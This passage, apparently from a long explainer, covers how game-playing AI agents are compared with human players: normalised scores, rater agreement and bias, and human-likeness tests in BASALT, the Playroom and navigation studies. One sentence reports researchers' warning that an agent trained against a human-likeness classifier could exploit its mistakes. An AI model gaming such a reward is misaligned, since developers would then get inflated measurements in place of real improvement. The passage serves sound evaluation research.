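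If raters had wrongly failed about 11 percent of all attempts regardless of how people played, the experts could not have scored close to 100 percent. Experts may have avoided most of the disputes behind the 41 rating problems by playing neatly, for example by standing every plant upright, or more careful raters may have judged them. We can't tell without the data, but if neat play was a reason, some failures in the "rating" half of the table also depended on the player.

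### The human-normalised score

Researchers often express an agent's result relative to human players with this formula:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of an agent that chooses its actions at random. A result of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it matched the human reference. The earlier comparison of SIMA with people used the same idea but replaced the random agent with one that received no instructions.

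Subtracting the random score matters when random play earns a substantial score. Suppose random play earns 60 points, a person 100 and an agent 70. Dividing 70 by 100 makes the agent look 70 percent as good as a person, but it has covered only a quarter of the gap between random and human play. AI GameStore divides by the human median without subtracting anything, so its percentages can include points that an agent would earn by pressing keys at random.

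The formula is still only as good as its human reference. Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA three times on GameWorld, where it succeeded at an average of 63.3 percent of the tasks. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that random play succeeds at 10 percent:

| Human reference | Human success rate | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.3% | (63.3 − 10) / (55.3 − 10) | 1.18 |
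| Practised player | 77.1% | (63.3 − 10) / (77.1 − 10) | 0.79 |

The agent is above human level if the novice sets the standard and below it if the practised player does. The 10 percent figure for random play is invented, but the conclusions would be the same with any lower figure. They are also the same on the benchmark's measure of partial progress, where the agent averaged 79.3 percent, the novice 64.1 percent and the practised player 82.6 percent.

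Han and colleagues used the novice as their reference and said so, which is reasonable for a comparison with first-time players. Reporting only that the agent passed human performance on GameWorld would leave out the practised student, who did better. That claim would also rest on a single novice, whose result could easily differ from another beginner's.

The formula also helps with the BASALT ratings, whose zero is arbitrary. Shifting or stretching the scale affects the agent, human and random scores alike, so it cancels out. On the cave task, GoUp's rating of 0.31 puts it 49 percent of the way from the random agent to the better human, and 56 percent of the way to the other human. On the waterfall task, it is 67 percent of the way to the better human. These percentages are distances on the rating scale, so they don't mean that GoUp's waterfalls were two thirds as good as the human's.

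The formula becomes unstable when people do little better than random play. If random play scores 10, people 12 and the agent 16, the normalised score is 3, although the agent beat people by only four points. A few such games can dominate a benchmark's mean score.

Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. They set the human median to 100 in each game and raised any score below 1 to 1, because a single zero would make the overall score zero. But the geometric mean can hide uneven performance. An agent that scores four times the human median in one game and a quarter of it in another gets √(400 × 25), or exactly 100, the same as a person who reaches the median in both.

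On the ten public AI GameStore games, three runs of VISTA with GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 120, 149 and 140. Each run scored above the human reference overall, though the agent may not have beaten the median player in every game. The reference was a single two-minute attempt, and people might well score higher on a second try.

### What to report about the players

Many of these problems are manageable if researchers say exactly what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its rules on human baselines apply equally well to games. They ask developers to report:

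- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited
- the human results, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the conditions of the human test, including what resources people could use
- the reason for the choice of human summary figure, if it is neither the mean nor the same measure used for the AI model

AI GameStore does well on the first and third points. It reports the number of players, the recruitment site, the players' average age and the exact length of each attempt. It also explains that the researchers wanted a comparison with typical players and that game scores can be heavily skewed, which supports using a median. Its description of the test makes the pauses for the models clear.

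GameWorld has far fewer players, two students, but it describes their experience precisely and reports their scores separately, which is better than averaging them. The average, 66.2 percent, would not represent either student's performance. It would also put VISTA's 63.3 percent just below "human level" and hide that the agent beat one student and lost to the other.

The STS falls short on the most basic point, because *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives neither the number of people behind the 73 percent nor the experts' results. However, its review of failures, which isn't on the checklist, adds information that a larger sample couldn't. Testing a thousand players instead of a hundred might have made the average more precise, but the average would still have included people who made no attempt.

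BASALT's human recordings are public, but its expert players were authors who already knew the tasks, which is a weakness. Using two or three skilled players from outside the project, with the same task descriptions as everyone else, would have given a better idea of how much this knowledge helped.

The most useful addition to ARC-AGI-3 would be the average score of all ten testers under the agents' rules, with zero for unfinished levels. The existing baseline could remain as the standard for efficient play, and readers could see how far it is above ordinary performance.

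For evaluations with no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. The 2021 BASALT leaderboard had no human players and used a behavioural cloning agent as its reference. Comparison with that agent could show that a new method was an improvement, but not how close it came to a person.

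## How reliable and how biased human raters are

The success rates of both people and agents in the Playhouse depend on human raters, as does the ranking of every player in BASALT. If raters disagree, a score depends partly on who watched the video. A bias that all the raters share makes the score wrong even when they agree. Researchers can detect disagreement by showing the same episode to several people, but this won't reveal a shared bias.

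### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of episodes on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for how often the raters would agree by chance. If an agent fails almost every time, two raters who mark "failure" without watching will almost always agree.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, allows for this luck:

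κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the raters would agree if each assigned passes and failures at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the episodes. Kappa in its basic form compares two raters, while alpha works with any number, even if each rated only some of the episodes. Alpha also lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. This suits side-by-side comparisons, where two raters who choose opposite players disagree more than if one of them had called a draw.

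The table shows two invented sets of 100 episodes, each rated by the same two people.

| | Agent that nearly always fails | Agent that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass it | 1 | 46 |
| Only rater A passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Both raters fail it | 91 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
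| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The raters agreed on 92 episodes in both columns. For the weak agent, they would have agreed on 90 or 91 by chance, because each of them failed it in 95 percent of episodes. At least one rater passed it in nine episodes, but both passed it in only one. Their verdicts show that the agent rarely succeeds, but they are of very little use for identifying which episodes were successes.

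Kappa is also hard to interpret when successes are rare, because a few mistakes by careful raters can bring it close to zero. This hardly matters if researchers only want to know whether an agent succeeds more than a tenth of the time, but it matters a lot if they are comparing agents that succeed 3 and 5 percent of the time, since mistaken passes could account for much of both scores. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa helps readers see which case applies.

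### How well the Playroom raters agreed

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* collected several ratings for some of its episodes. It treated the majority verdict as correct, counted a tie as a failure, and measured how many individual ratings matched the majority. For human players, about 92 percent of ratings matched in one role and 88 percent in the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which figure is for setters and which is for solvers.

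For agents acting as solvers, agreement was higher the worse the agent was:

| Agent | Success rate | Ratings that match the majority | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, with setter replay | 57.0% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| With interactive training | 46.8% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| With auxiliary objectives | 37.3% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.1% | 94.1% | 89.9% |
| Behavioural cloning, without vision | 2.3% | 98.2% | 84.3% |

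Balanced accuracy averages how often raters match the majority when it passed an episode and how often they match it when it failed one, so successes and failures count equally, however rare either is. By this measure, the raters were no more reliable on the agent without vision than on the others. The 98 percent agreement is high mostly because that agent almost always fails, so a rater who marked every episode a failure without watching it would have agreed with the majority nearly as often.

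The last row contains enough information to separate the two halves. Let s be the share of majority passes that an individual rater also passed, and r the share of majority failures that the rater also failed:

(s + r) / 2 = 0.843
0.023s + 0.977r = 0.982

The solution is s ≈ 0.70 and r ≈ 0.99. When most raters thought the agent had succeeded, about three in ten ratings marked it as a failure. This estimate is rough because the balanced accuracy has a margin of ±4 points and the 2.3 percent comes from a larger set of episodes.

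Assuming that raters make their errors independently, we can roughly estimate kappa from these shares as about 0.4 for the agent without vision and just under 0.6 for the best agent. The agent without vision has the lower kappa even though it has the highest percent agreement.

Agreement with the majority somewhat overstates how reliable raters are, because each rater's own verdict counts toward the majority. If three raters decided by flipping coins, each would still match the majority 75 percent of the time. The researchers also didn't separate disagreements over what an instruction meant, such as how close counts as "near", from those caused by misreading or inattention.

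The researchers improved consistency by simplifying the question. The rating tool originally let people draw a curve showing how well the player was doing at each moment, but this took a long time, and it was hard to get consistent curves across raters and prompts. The researchers switched to asking whether the player succeeded and, if so, when. These verdicts were quicker to collect and easier to compare, but they didn't record partial progress.

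### How errors change a success rate

Agreement among raters doesn't show whether they are right. To measure their accuracy, DeepMind randomly mixed episodes with known correct labels into the raters' work for the Standardised Test Suite. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters achieved close to 90 percent balanced accuracy on these episodes, which is consistent with the earlier study, where an additional set of human ratings averaged 90.24 percent.

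Suppose raters wrongly fail 10 percent of successes and wrongly pass 10 percent of failures. If the true success rate is p, the rate they report is:

observed rate = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If raters mistake 10 percent of successes for failures and 10 percent of failures for successes, a player who always succeeds appears to succeed 90 percent of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 70 percent appears to succeed 66 percent of the time, and one that never succeeds appears to succeed 10 percent of the time. These errors move scores towards 50 percent, so a true gap of 30 points between a person and an agent shrinks to 24.

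The STS researchers concluded that rating errors add little variance to their results, which is reasonable because random errors largely average out over 1,600 continuations. But the shift towards the middle remains, and it can be as large as 10 points, while the score's standard error with that many continuations is about 1 point for these scenarios.

A balanced accuracy of 90 percent could also hide very uneven errors. Strict raters might recognise 99 percent of failures but only 81 percent of successes, and lenient raters might do the reverse. Both groups would average 90 percent, but an agent with a true success rate of 70 percent would score 57 percent with the strict raters and 75 percent with the lenient ones. Researchers therefore need to publish the error rates for successes and failures separately.

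### Correcting the score, and when the correction fails

If researchers know the two error rates, they can work backwards from the observed score. Let h be the share of real successes that raters pass, and f the share of real failures that they pass by mistake. If q is the observed rate, then:

q = hp + f(1 − p)

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an observed 66 percent becomes (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 70 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test.

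Correcting the score adds uncertainty because researchers have to estimate h and f too. Suppose they use 100 known successes and 100 known failures, and raters get 90 of each right. Each error rate has a standard error of 3 points. For an observed score of 66 percent over 1,600 independent episodes, the standard error rises from about 1.2 points before the correction to 3.2 points after it. Rating more of the agent's episodes would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small reference set.

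A more serious problem arises if raters' error rates differ between players. Suppose a person and an agent both succeed 80 percent of the time. Raters pass 95 percent of the person's successes but only 85 percent of the agent's, perhaps because the agent moves awkwardly, and they wrongly pass 10 percent of failures by either. The person then scores 78 percent and the agent 70 percent. If researchers correct both scores with the average values, h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, they get 85 and 75 percent. The correction widens the measured gap from 8 points to 10, even though the two players succeed equally often.

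The Playroom figures suggest that error rates vary between players. If raters had wrongly passed 10 percent of every agent's failures, the formula would give the agent without vision, which scored 2.3 percent, an impossible success rate of about −10 percent. The calculation above suggests that individual raters passed only about 1 percent of the episodes that the majority failed for this agent. For human players, whom raters gave a success rate of about 93 percent on instruction-following tasks, the same calculation gives about 16 percent.

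Part of that difference comes from counting ties as failures, because every tied episode then includes a rating that counts as a mistaken pass. But the direction makes sense, because an agent that can't see fails obviously, while a person who fails has often picked up the right object and put it in slightly the wrong place.

Differences in video length could also have biased the comparison between people and agents. When two people played, the setter could end the episode once the solver had succeeded or was certain to fail. When an agent responded to a replayed setter, the episode always ran for two minutes. Raters could have taken an early ending as a sign of success, and only the human videos could end early.

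The researchers also cut each solver's video to at most 60 seconds after the instruction, because more than 95 percent of human episodes finished within that time. Even raters who followed their instructions perfectly would have marked an agent that succeeded after 70 seconds as failing. This error would mostly affect agents.

Researchers can deal with much of the unreliability and bias in human ratings by using separate reference sets for human players and agents, each with a mix of clear and borderline episodes. If they choose only clear episodes, raters will look more accurate than they are in ordinary work. Borderline episodes are harder to include because someone has to decide the correct labels, and experts may also disagree.

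A claim that an agent matches human players depends more on raters having equal error rates for both than on those rates being low. If both score 73 percent and raters err 10 percent of the time on each, both corrected scores are 79 percent. If the error rates differ, the agent and the humans could get equal scores even though one performs better.

### What several raters can fix

Taking a majority verdict reduces random mistakes very effectively. If each of five raters, the number who rated each SIMA 2 video, is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

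0.9⁵ + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 10(0.9³)(0.1²) = 0.991

Three raters would reach 97 percent.

The calculation fails if the raters share a misunderstanding. Suppose the instruction misleads everyone in 8 percent of episodes, and raters make independent errors in about 2 percent of the rest. Each rater is still right about 90 percent of the time, as before. But a majority of five is right in only 92 percent of episodes, and a hundred raters would do no better.

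DeepMind's review of 100 failed human attempts suggests roughly how much voting could help. A vote among five raters would probably remove most of the outright rating mistakes. It would help with the strict verdicts only if most raters were more lenient than the one who gave the verdict. Where the player's answer was ambiguous, more votes would show which interpretation is more popular but not which one the setter intended.

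At BASALT's average cost, five verdicts on each of its 3,049 comparisons would also have cost about $74,000 instead of $15,000. For ranking agents, the money is better spent on new pairs of videos, which help average out both rater errors and an agent's luck on one seed. Another verdict on the same pair helps only with rater errors. Multiple ratings make more sense when the verdict on each pair matters, as in a reference set.

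### Strict raters and unclear instructions

Strictness and ambiguity are the biases with the clearest evidence from game recordings, because DeepMind's review counted them. The review covered only failures, so it provides no evidence about lenient raters, who might pass an attempt in which the toy barely left the floor.

A strict rater does less harm if every agent gets the same mix of raters. Every agent's score falls, but their order should stay roughly the same. If a strict rater judges most of one agent's episodes, that agent looks worse than it should compared with its rivals. Researchers can prevent this by assigning episodes to raters at random. They can also identify unusually strict raters by comparing how often each rater passes the same agents.

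Random assignment doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction, because everyone reads the same words. To tell ambiguity from carelessness, researchers can show raters some episodes again a few weeks later. A careless rater will often correct the mistake, while someone who counts off-white as white will probably give the same answer. They could then rewrite the unclear instructions, accept both answers, or leave those episodes out of the score.

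### Biases with weaker evidence

#### Screen position

BASALT's raters saw two videos side by side. Survey researchers have found that the order of options can affect people's answers, so a video's position could plausibly affect ratings too, but Milani and colleagues don't report checking for this in BEDD. A preference for the left would add noise without favouring any agent if the site assigned sides at random, but a new agent that was always on the left could gain an unfair advantage.

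The published answers record which side won, so anyone can test whether raters favor the left or right player. There were 1,914 decisive verdicts in 2022. If sides were assigned at random and raters had no side bias, the left player should win half of them, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A preference as small as 53 to 47 would probably be detectable.

#### Fatigue

The Playroom researchers found that full-length episodes were slower and harder to rate because longer recordings required more concentration and more precise mouse control, so they cut the parts that were unlikely to affect the verdict. This is evidence that the work was demanding, but it doesn't show how many errors fatigue caused.

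BASALT's most active rater made roughly 300 comparisons, about 10 percent of the total. At the average speed, that would take 26 hours of watching Minecraft videos. In other kinds of work, people tend to become less attentive over long hours of repetitive checking, so this rater's later verdicts may have been less careful than the early ones. Researchers could test for this by placing reference episodes throughout each session and comparing raters' accuracy on them at the start and the end.

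Pay may also have encouraged raters to rush. The organisers paid $3.75 per comparison, aiming for $15 an hour, but raters worked three times as fast as expected and earned nearly $44 an hour. Rating times varied widely, so many comparisons must have taken well under the five-minute average. Some were probably quick because the result was obvious, such as when one agent finished a pen and the other never moved.

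#### Little knowledge of the game

A rater who doesn't know Minecraft could mistake a hole the player dug for a natural cave, or fail to notice that a house uses materials from the wrong kind of village. But the BASALT papers don't compare the verdicts of experienced and inexperienced raters.

Milani and colleagues printed one randomly chosen justification for each of the four tasks and concluded that the raters generally understood the game and the requirements. One rater complained that a player "went AFK" (away from the keyboard), and another noticed that a house used the wrong type of block. These comments are encouraging, but four out of 3,049 are too few to show how common such knowledge was.

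#### Prejudice against bots

Raters may also give a player a lower rating because they think it is a bot. In experiments with pictures and writing, people have often given lower ratings to work they believed an AI had made. BASALT's form could have encouraged a similar reaction, because raters answered which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player" right before they answered which player was better overall.

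One rater in the animal pen task wrote that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". That player deserved to lose for doing nothing, so the comment isn't evidence of prejudice. Prejudice is hard to identify because bot-like behaviour and poor performance usually go together. For example, an agent that walks into a wall for a minute looks like a bot and also wastes time.

A fair test would need to change what raters believe without changing what they see. For example, researchers could show everyone the same videos of human players and tell half the raters that one player in each pair was a bot. If this group preferred that player less often than the other raters did, the label would be the reason. A simpler precaution is to ask raters for their overall verdict before asking how human-like each player seemed.

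### Screening raters in BASALT 2022

The BASALT organisers used several safeguards when they hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each one is good at catching certain problems:

| Safeguard | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 accepted tasks on the site, with 99 percent or more of the worker's tasks accepted | New accounts and workers with a record of poor work | Experienced workers who know how to do the minimum |
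| Eight-question Minecraft test, with a pass mark of 65 percent | People who don't know the game | Basic players who know little about building or village styles |
| Written justification of at least 100 characters | People who click without watching | Fluent explanations of a biased or mistaken verdict |
| Organisers' review of the justifications | Copied or irrelevant text | Biases that careful raters share |

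The Minecraft test used tick-box questions about basic facts, such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. The score counted every box that the worker correctly ticked or left empty. Someone guessing at random would get about half the boxes right, so the 65 percent threshold is fairly low. The task description also asked for at least five hours of Minecraft experience, but the organisers had to rely on the workers' own reports.

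The written justifications proved more useful. In the 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues report removing 417 low-quality answers, about 12 percent of the total. They say that requiring written justifications helped substantially in finding these answers, and they recommend them for other competitions.

This filter could also remove some honest work. A rater who sees several pairs of agents wandering aimlessly might write nearly the same sentence each time, and a reviewer could mistake the answers for copied text. If that happened often, the organisers would have removed too many draws, making the agents look easier to tell apart than they were. The BEDD release lists the workers whose answers the organisers rejected, so other researchers can examine those decisions and recalculate the ranking.

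The filter would probably be weaker now than in 2022, because a worker can ask a chatbot for a plausible paragraph about two Minecraft players without watching either video. A justification that mentions a specific event, such as an animal escaping, is harder to fake and easier for an organiser to check.

Sixty-five raters is a reasonably varied group, but about ten of them gave more than 100 answers each, and the most active gave 300. Those ten or so supplied at least 1,200 verdicts, about 40 percent of the total. If a few of them had unusual tastes in waterfalls, they could have noticeably affected the ranking. The organisers could have capped the number of answers from each rater, or checked whether the ranking changed when they left out one active rater at a time.

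BEDD also does not report how often two raters reached the same verdict on the same pair of videos. At just under $5 per comparison, having a second person judge 200 pairs would have cost about $1,000, or 7 percent of the budget.

The existing data may already contain enough repeated comparisons to estimate agreement. If each of the seventeen players has one video for each of the eleven seeds, there are 1,496 possible pairs of videos per task. If the site had chosen 700 pairs at random, about 140 would have repeated an earlier pair. It favoured closely matched players, which should have produced more repeats. Those repeats would overrepresent difficult comparisons, so agreement on them would probably be lower than across the whole competition.

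## Judging whether behaviour looks human

Human-likeness is how closely an agent's behaviour looks like a person's, regardless of how well the agent does the task. A success rating can't measure it, because an agent may reach its goal every time while swinging the camera in a way no player would. An agent may also fail in the way a person might. In a quarter of the failed human attempts that DeepMind reviewed, the player did nothing, so an agent that stood still could pass for one of those players.

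Game developers have practical reasons to want agents that play like people. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) wanted bots that could train new players and fill in for absent teammates. They point out that playing like an expert human in a team is a different objective from playing to win. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) mention agents that beat world champions but played so unusually that they made poor teammates for people.

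### Test formats and the score for guessing

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) finds that researchers most often assess game agents with some version of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the game versions, the judge watches or plays the game instead of holding a conversation.

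| Format | What the rater does | Result if raters can't tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with one human | Picks the human | Right 50% of the time |
| Single video | Labels it human or agent | Humans and agents get the label "human" equally often |
| Playing alongside | Labels each player, or picks the one human among k players | Equal labels, or right 1/k of the time |
| Pair from a mixed pool | Picks the more human-like player, though both may be agents | Every player wins half its comparisons |

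Single videos need the most care. Let h be the share of human videos that raters label human, and a the share of agent videos that they label human. With equal numbers of each:

accuracy = (h + 1 − a) / 2

When raters see equal numbers of examples of human and agent play, their accuracy is 50 percent if they label the agent human as often as they label people human. An agent that "fools raters half the time" may still be easy to tell apart from people. For example, if raters label people human 90 percent of the time and the agent human 50 percent of the time, their accuracy is 70 percent.

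BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, tested whether bots could pass as human players in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In its later years, players used a special in-game gun to label their opponents as human or bot during the match. In 2012, judges labelled the two winning bots human about 52 percent of the time, but the human players averaged only about 40 percent. With equal numbers of these bots and humans, the judges would have been right 44 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If the bots had played like those people, they would also have scored about 40 percent. They seem to have matched the judges' idea of a human player better than the real players did.

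Playing alongside the agent lets a judge test it, for example by blocking its path, but it also distracts the judge. Durst and colleagues had experts play with and against their bots, but the results were inconclusive because the players were too engrossed in the game to study anyone's movement. Milani and colleagues cite earlier work in which judging during play became an extra game mechanic, so some players concentrated on the match and others on the judging. Both research teams relied mainly on recorded videos.

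### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested one narrow skill, running across a large map in a commercial game to one of 16 possible goals. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the goal's direction and distance. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both learned to reach the goal reliably, so failure to reach it wouldn't distinguish them from human players.

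Seven people who knew the map well supplied the human recordings. They had to stop each recording by hand, which left them standing still at the end, so the researchers cut the final 1–3 seconds. Otherwise, raters could have identified the human by the pause instead of by how the player ran.

Sixty raters watched pairs of videos with matching goals and chose the one they thought was more likely to be human. Each rater saw six pairs showing a human and an agent, and four pairs showing two agents.

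| Comparison | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human against hybrid agent | 30 | Picked the human 84% of the time |
| Human against symbolic agent | 30 | Picked the human 77% of the time |
| Hybrid against symbolic agent | The 30 who had the human–hybrid pairs | Picked the hybrid 78% of the time |
| Hybrid against symbolic agent | The 30 who had the human–symbolic pairs | Picked the hybrid 62% of the time |

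Individual raters made mistakes, but the majority picked the human in all twelve pairs that contained one.

The results don't fit a single scale of human-likeness. Raters found the hybrid agent more human-like than the symbolic one, yet they were better at telling the hybrid from a person. Video length may be one reason. When Milani and colleagues repeated the comparisons, the symbolic agent's videos averaged 8.3 seconds and the hybrid's 15.3, so raters had less time to notice anything odd about the symbolic agent. The difference in accuracy, 84 versus 77 percent, was also barely significant, and it disappeared in the repeat.

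The two groups also gave different results for the same comparison between agents, with 78 percent in one group and 62 percent in the other. Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the agents' videos across the groups, and they suggest that a rater's judgement may depend on which other videos the rater has seen. If so, human-likeness scores from different studies can't be compared directly, even for the same agent.

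### Classifiers that stand in for the raters

Devlin and colleagues then trained six kinds of classifier to do the raters' job automatically. They used 100 human and 198 agent recordings, each labelled with its true source, and none of the raters' judgements. They trained each kind five times and tested it on the video pairs the raters had judged, which came from different people and different saved versions of the agents than the training recordings.

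| What the classifier received | Agreed with the raters' majority, human–agent pairs | Agreed with the raters' majority, agent–agent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 48% |
| Positions in sequence | 85% | 40% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | 23% |
| Video frames in sequence | 77% | 43% |
| The route drawn from above | 58% | 53% |
| The whole video squeezed into one image | 72% | 48% |

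Random guessing would average 50 percent in both columns. The best classifiers did much better on pairs that included a human. They used only the player's coordinates, which raters never saw. The researchers think the classifiers that used video overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training recordings that didn't carry over to new ones.

The 85 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems for a classifier's ability to reproduce human judgements. In every human–agent pair, most raters correctly identified the human, so a classifier that did the same would agree with them even if it relied on some trace of the agents' controls that no rater noticed.

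The pairs with two agents are a better test of whether the classifiers agree with the raters about what looks human, and no classifier did clearly better than chance on them. This isn't surprising, because the training labels put both agents in the same category and so didn't indicate which was more human-like. However, there were only eight such pairs, so the standard error for random guessing is about 18 percentage points, and a modest ability to rank agents could have gone undetected.

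A developer needs this kind of comparison between agents to tell whether a new version moves more like a person than the last one. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the classifier's output as a reward during training, because the agent could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### What raters look for

*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) studies hundreds of judgements to find which characteristics people consider human. It concentrates on a newer agent that raters couldn't reliably tell from a person. *Navigates Like Me*, by many of the same researchers, explains how they built such an agent and which cues raters mentioned.

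The researchers watched the symbolic and hybrid agents and saw that they turned or swung the camera suddenly, often hit walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. The new agent lost reward for each of these faults and could turn by six angles on each side instead of three.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged six pairs. The median rater picked the human in five of the six against either older agent, but in only three of six against the new one. The new agent seemed much more human to raters, even though all three agents took about the same time to reach the goal after training.

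The evidence that raters were purely guessing is weaker. All 92 raters of the new agent saw the same six pairs, so adding raters didn't add examples of its behaviour. The median is also a coarse measure with so few pairs. If every rater had a 55 percent chance of being right on each pair, the median would most likely still be three out of six.

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the raters' written explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common cues were smooth movement, a sense of purpose, and attention to the surroundings, such as staying on a path or collecting useful items. Raters generally said the player they thought was human showed more of these qualities.

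Raters interpreted the same cues differently. Accurate and inaccurate raters mentioned smoothness about equally often, but accurate raters more often took it as a sign of a person, while inaccurate raters more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Treating smoothness as a sign of a machine would work against a better agent, so accuracy depends partly on whether a rater's beliefs about AI fit the agent they are judging. Experience with video games didn't predict accuracy. Confidence wasn't a good guide either, because raters were equally unsure about the symbolic agent, which they usually identified as a machine, and the new agent, which they usually didn't.

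Raters were asked which video showed someone navigating as a human would "in the real world", which could mean either in real life or when playing a video game. One rater objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from such a height. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because players get distracted and look away. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, two were about real life, and the other 40 could have been about either. Researchers should tell raters which they mean, because an agent can look as if a human player is controlling it without moving as a person would in real life.

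### Does the better player simply look more human?

Acting with purpose and paying attention to the surroundings make a player look human, but they also help the player complete a task, so some overlap between skill and human-likeness is unavoidable. In 2021, Shah and colleagues awarded KAIROS both the main BASALT prize and the human-likeness prize, which is consistent with a large overlap.

KAIROS won the human-likeness prize with an agent that learned to move around from human recordings but relied on hand-written routines for much of its other behaviour. Obsidian learned purely by imitation and finished close behind in the main ranking, but it didn't win the prize. This is surprising if copying people is what makes an agent look human. Raters may have found KAIROS's movements more natural, or they may have given it credit for its much better waterfalls.

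The 2022 results leave the same uncertainty, because no agent beat the human players on either skill or human-likeness. Asking about human-likeness immediately before overall quality may also have made raters' two answers more similar.

BEDD's published answers could help separate human-likeness from success in raters' judgments. A researcher could take the cave comparisons in which the rater said that both players had found a cave, or that neither had, and check how often the rater still judged the human more human-like. If that preference almost vanished, raters were probably relying on success. This would be only a partial test, because the players would still differ in how quickly or sensibly they searched.

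Studies of other games show that skill only partly explains whether behaviour looks human. In the navigation test, raters recognised agents as artificial even though the agents reached the goal very reliably. Durst and colleagues provide another example from Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. Fifteen people, from novices to top-ranked players, watched four versions of each of eight rounds, played by professionals, a bot that had learned its movement from 123 hours of professional play, a bot with expert-written movement rules, and the game's own bots. They ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of humans.

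The professionals came first, the learned bot second, the rule-based bot third and the game's own bots last. The rule-based bot stopped moving whenever it saw an enemy, which made its shots more accurate than the professionals'. Experienced players don't always do this, and expert raters criticised the bot as too rigid. Its accuracy didn't make it look more human, although it also died sooner, so it wasn't the better player overall.

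Durst and colleagues report that the learned bot's human-likeness rating was 16 to 59 percent higher than the other bots' ratings. The ratings can be used to rank the bots, but the percentages aren't informative because TrueSkill's zero is arbitrary.

A similar problem affects *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), which compared people with seven kinds of agent. Raters chose the human as more human-like in 74 percent of its comparisons, the best agent in 71 percent, behavioural cloning in 43 percent and the weakest agent in 14 percent. The eight figures average exactly 50 percent, as they should when each player is compared with the others equally often. The three-point gap between the human and the best agent therefore reflects how each did against the whole pool. Their direct comparisons are needed to show whether raters could tell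 the two apart.

### Whether passing as human shows competence

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, argues that the Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence because some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is not humanlike. The test also discourages a machine from being too good, since a perfect answer would reveal that it is a machine. A game agent that aims better than any person would be revealed in the same way.

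Still, under some conditions, being indistinguishable from people does support a claim about competence. Suppose raters see complete episodes, pick the player who succeeded as the human, and guess if both succeeded or both failed. Then:

accuracy = ½ + (human success rate − agent success rate) / 2

Ryu and colleagues reported that people succeeded at the BASALT waterfall task 100 percent of the time and GoUp 36 percent. Raters who assumed that the player who succeeded was the human, and guessed when the outcomes were the same, would identify the human 82 percent of the time. With a 10-point gap in success rates, they would be right 55 percent of the time.

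The inference fails if the people also do badly. In SIMA 2's evaluation, the newcomers to Minecraft succeeded at about 19 percent of their tasks. Raters using this strategy would identify an agent that failed every task only about 60 percent of the time, and researchers running a small study could easily mistake that for guessing. The inference also fails if raters can't see the outcome. The Counter-Strike videos had a median length of 17 seconds, while a player in BASALT may need several minutes to build a house. It fails too if raters ignore the outcome because they are watching how smoothly the player turns.

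The researchers judged the new navigation agent's competence by measuring how quickly it reached the goal. Raters also failed to pick out the human, which is evidence that the agent's style of running looked human. The researchers had switched off the full game's fighting and teamwork for the test, so neither result covers them.

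## Losses, scripted tests and behavioural counts

Human ratings are too slow to guide everyday training. A team that saves a new version of its agent every few hours can't send each one to dozens of raters, so it needs automatic measures. The easiest to compute are how well the agent predicts human actions, whether it passes scripted tests, and how much it moves or builds. These are good at identifying bad agents but much less reliable for choosing between good ones.

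### Predicting the human's next action

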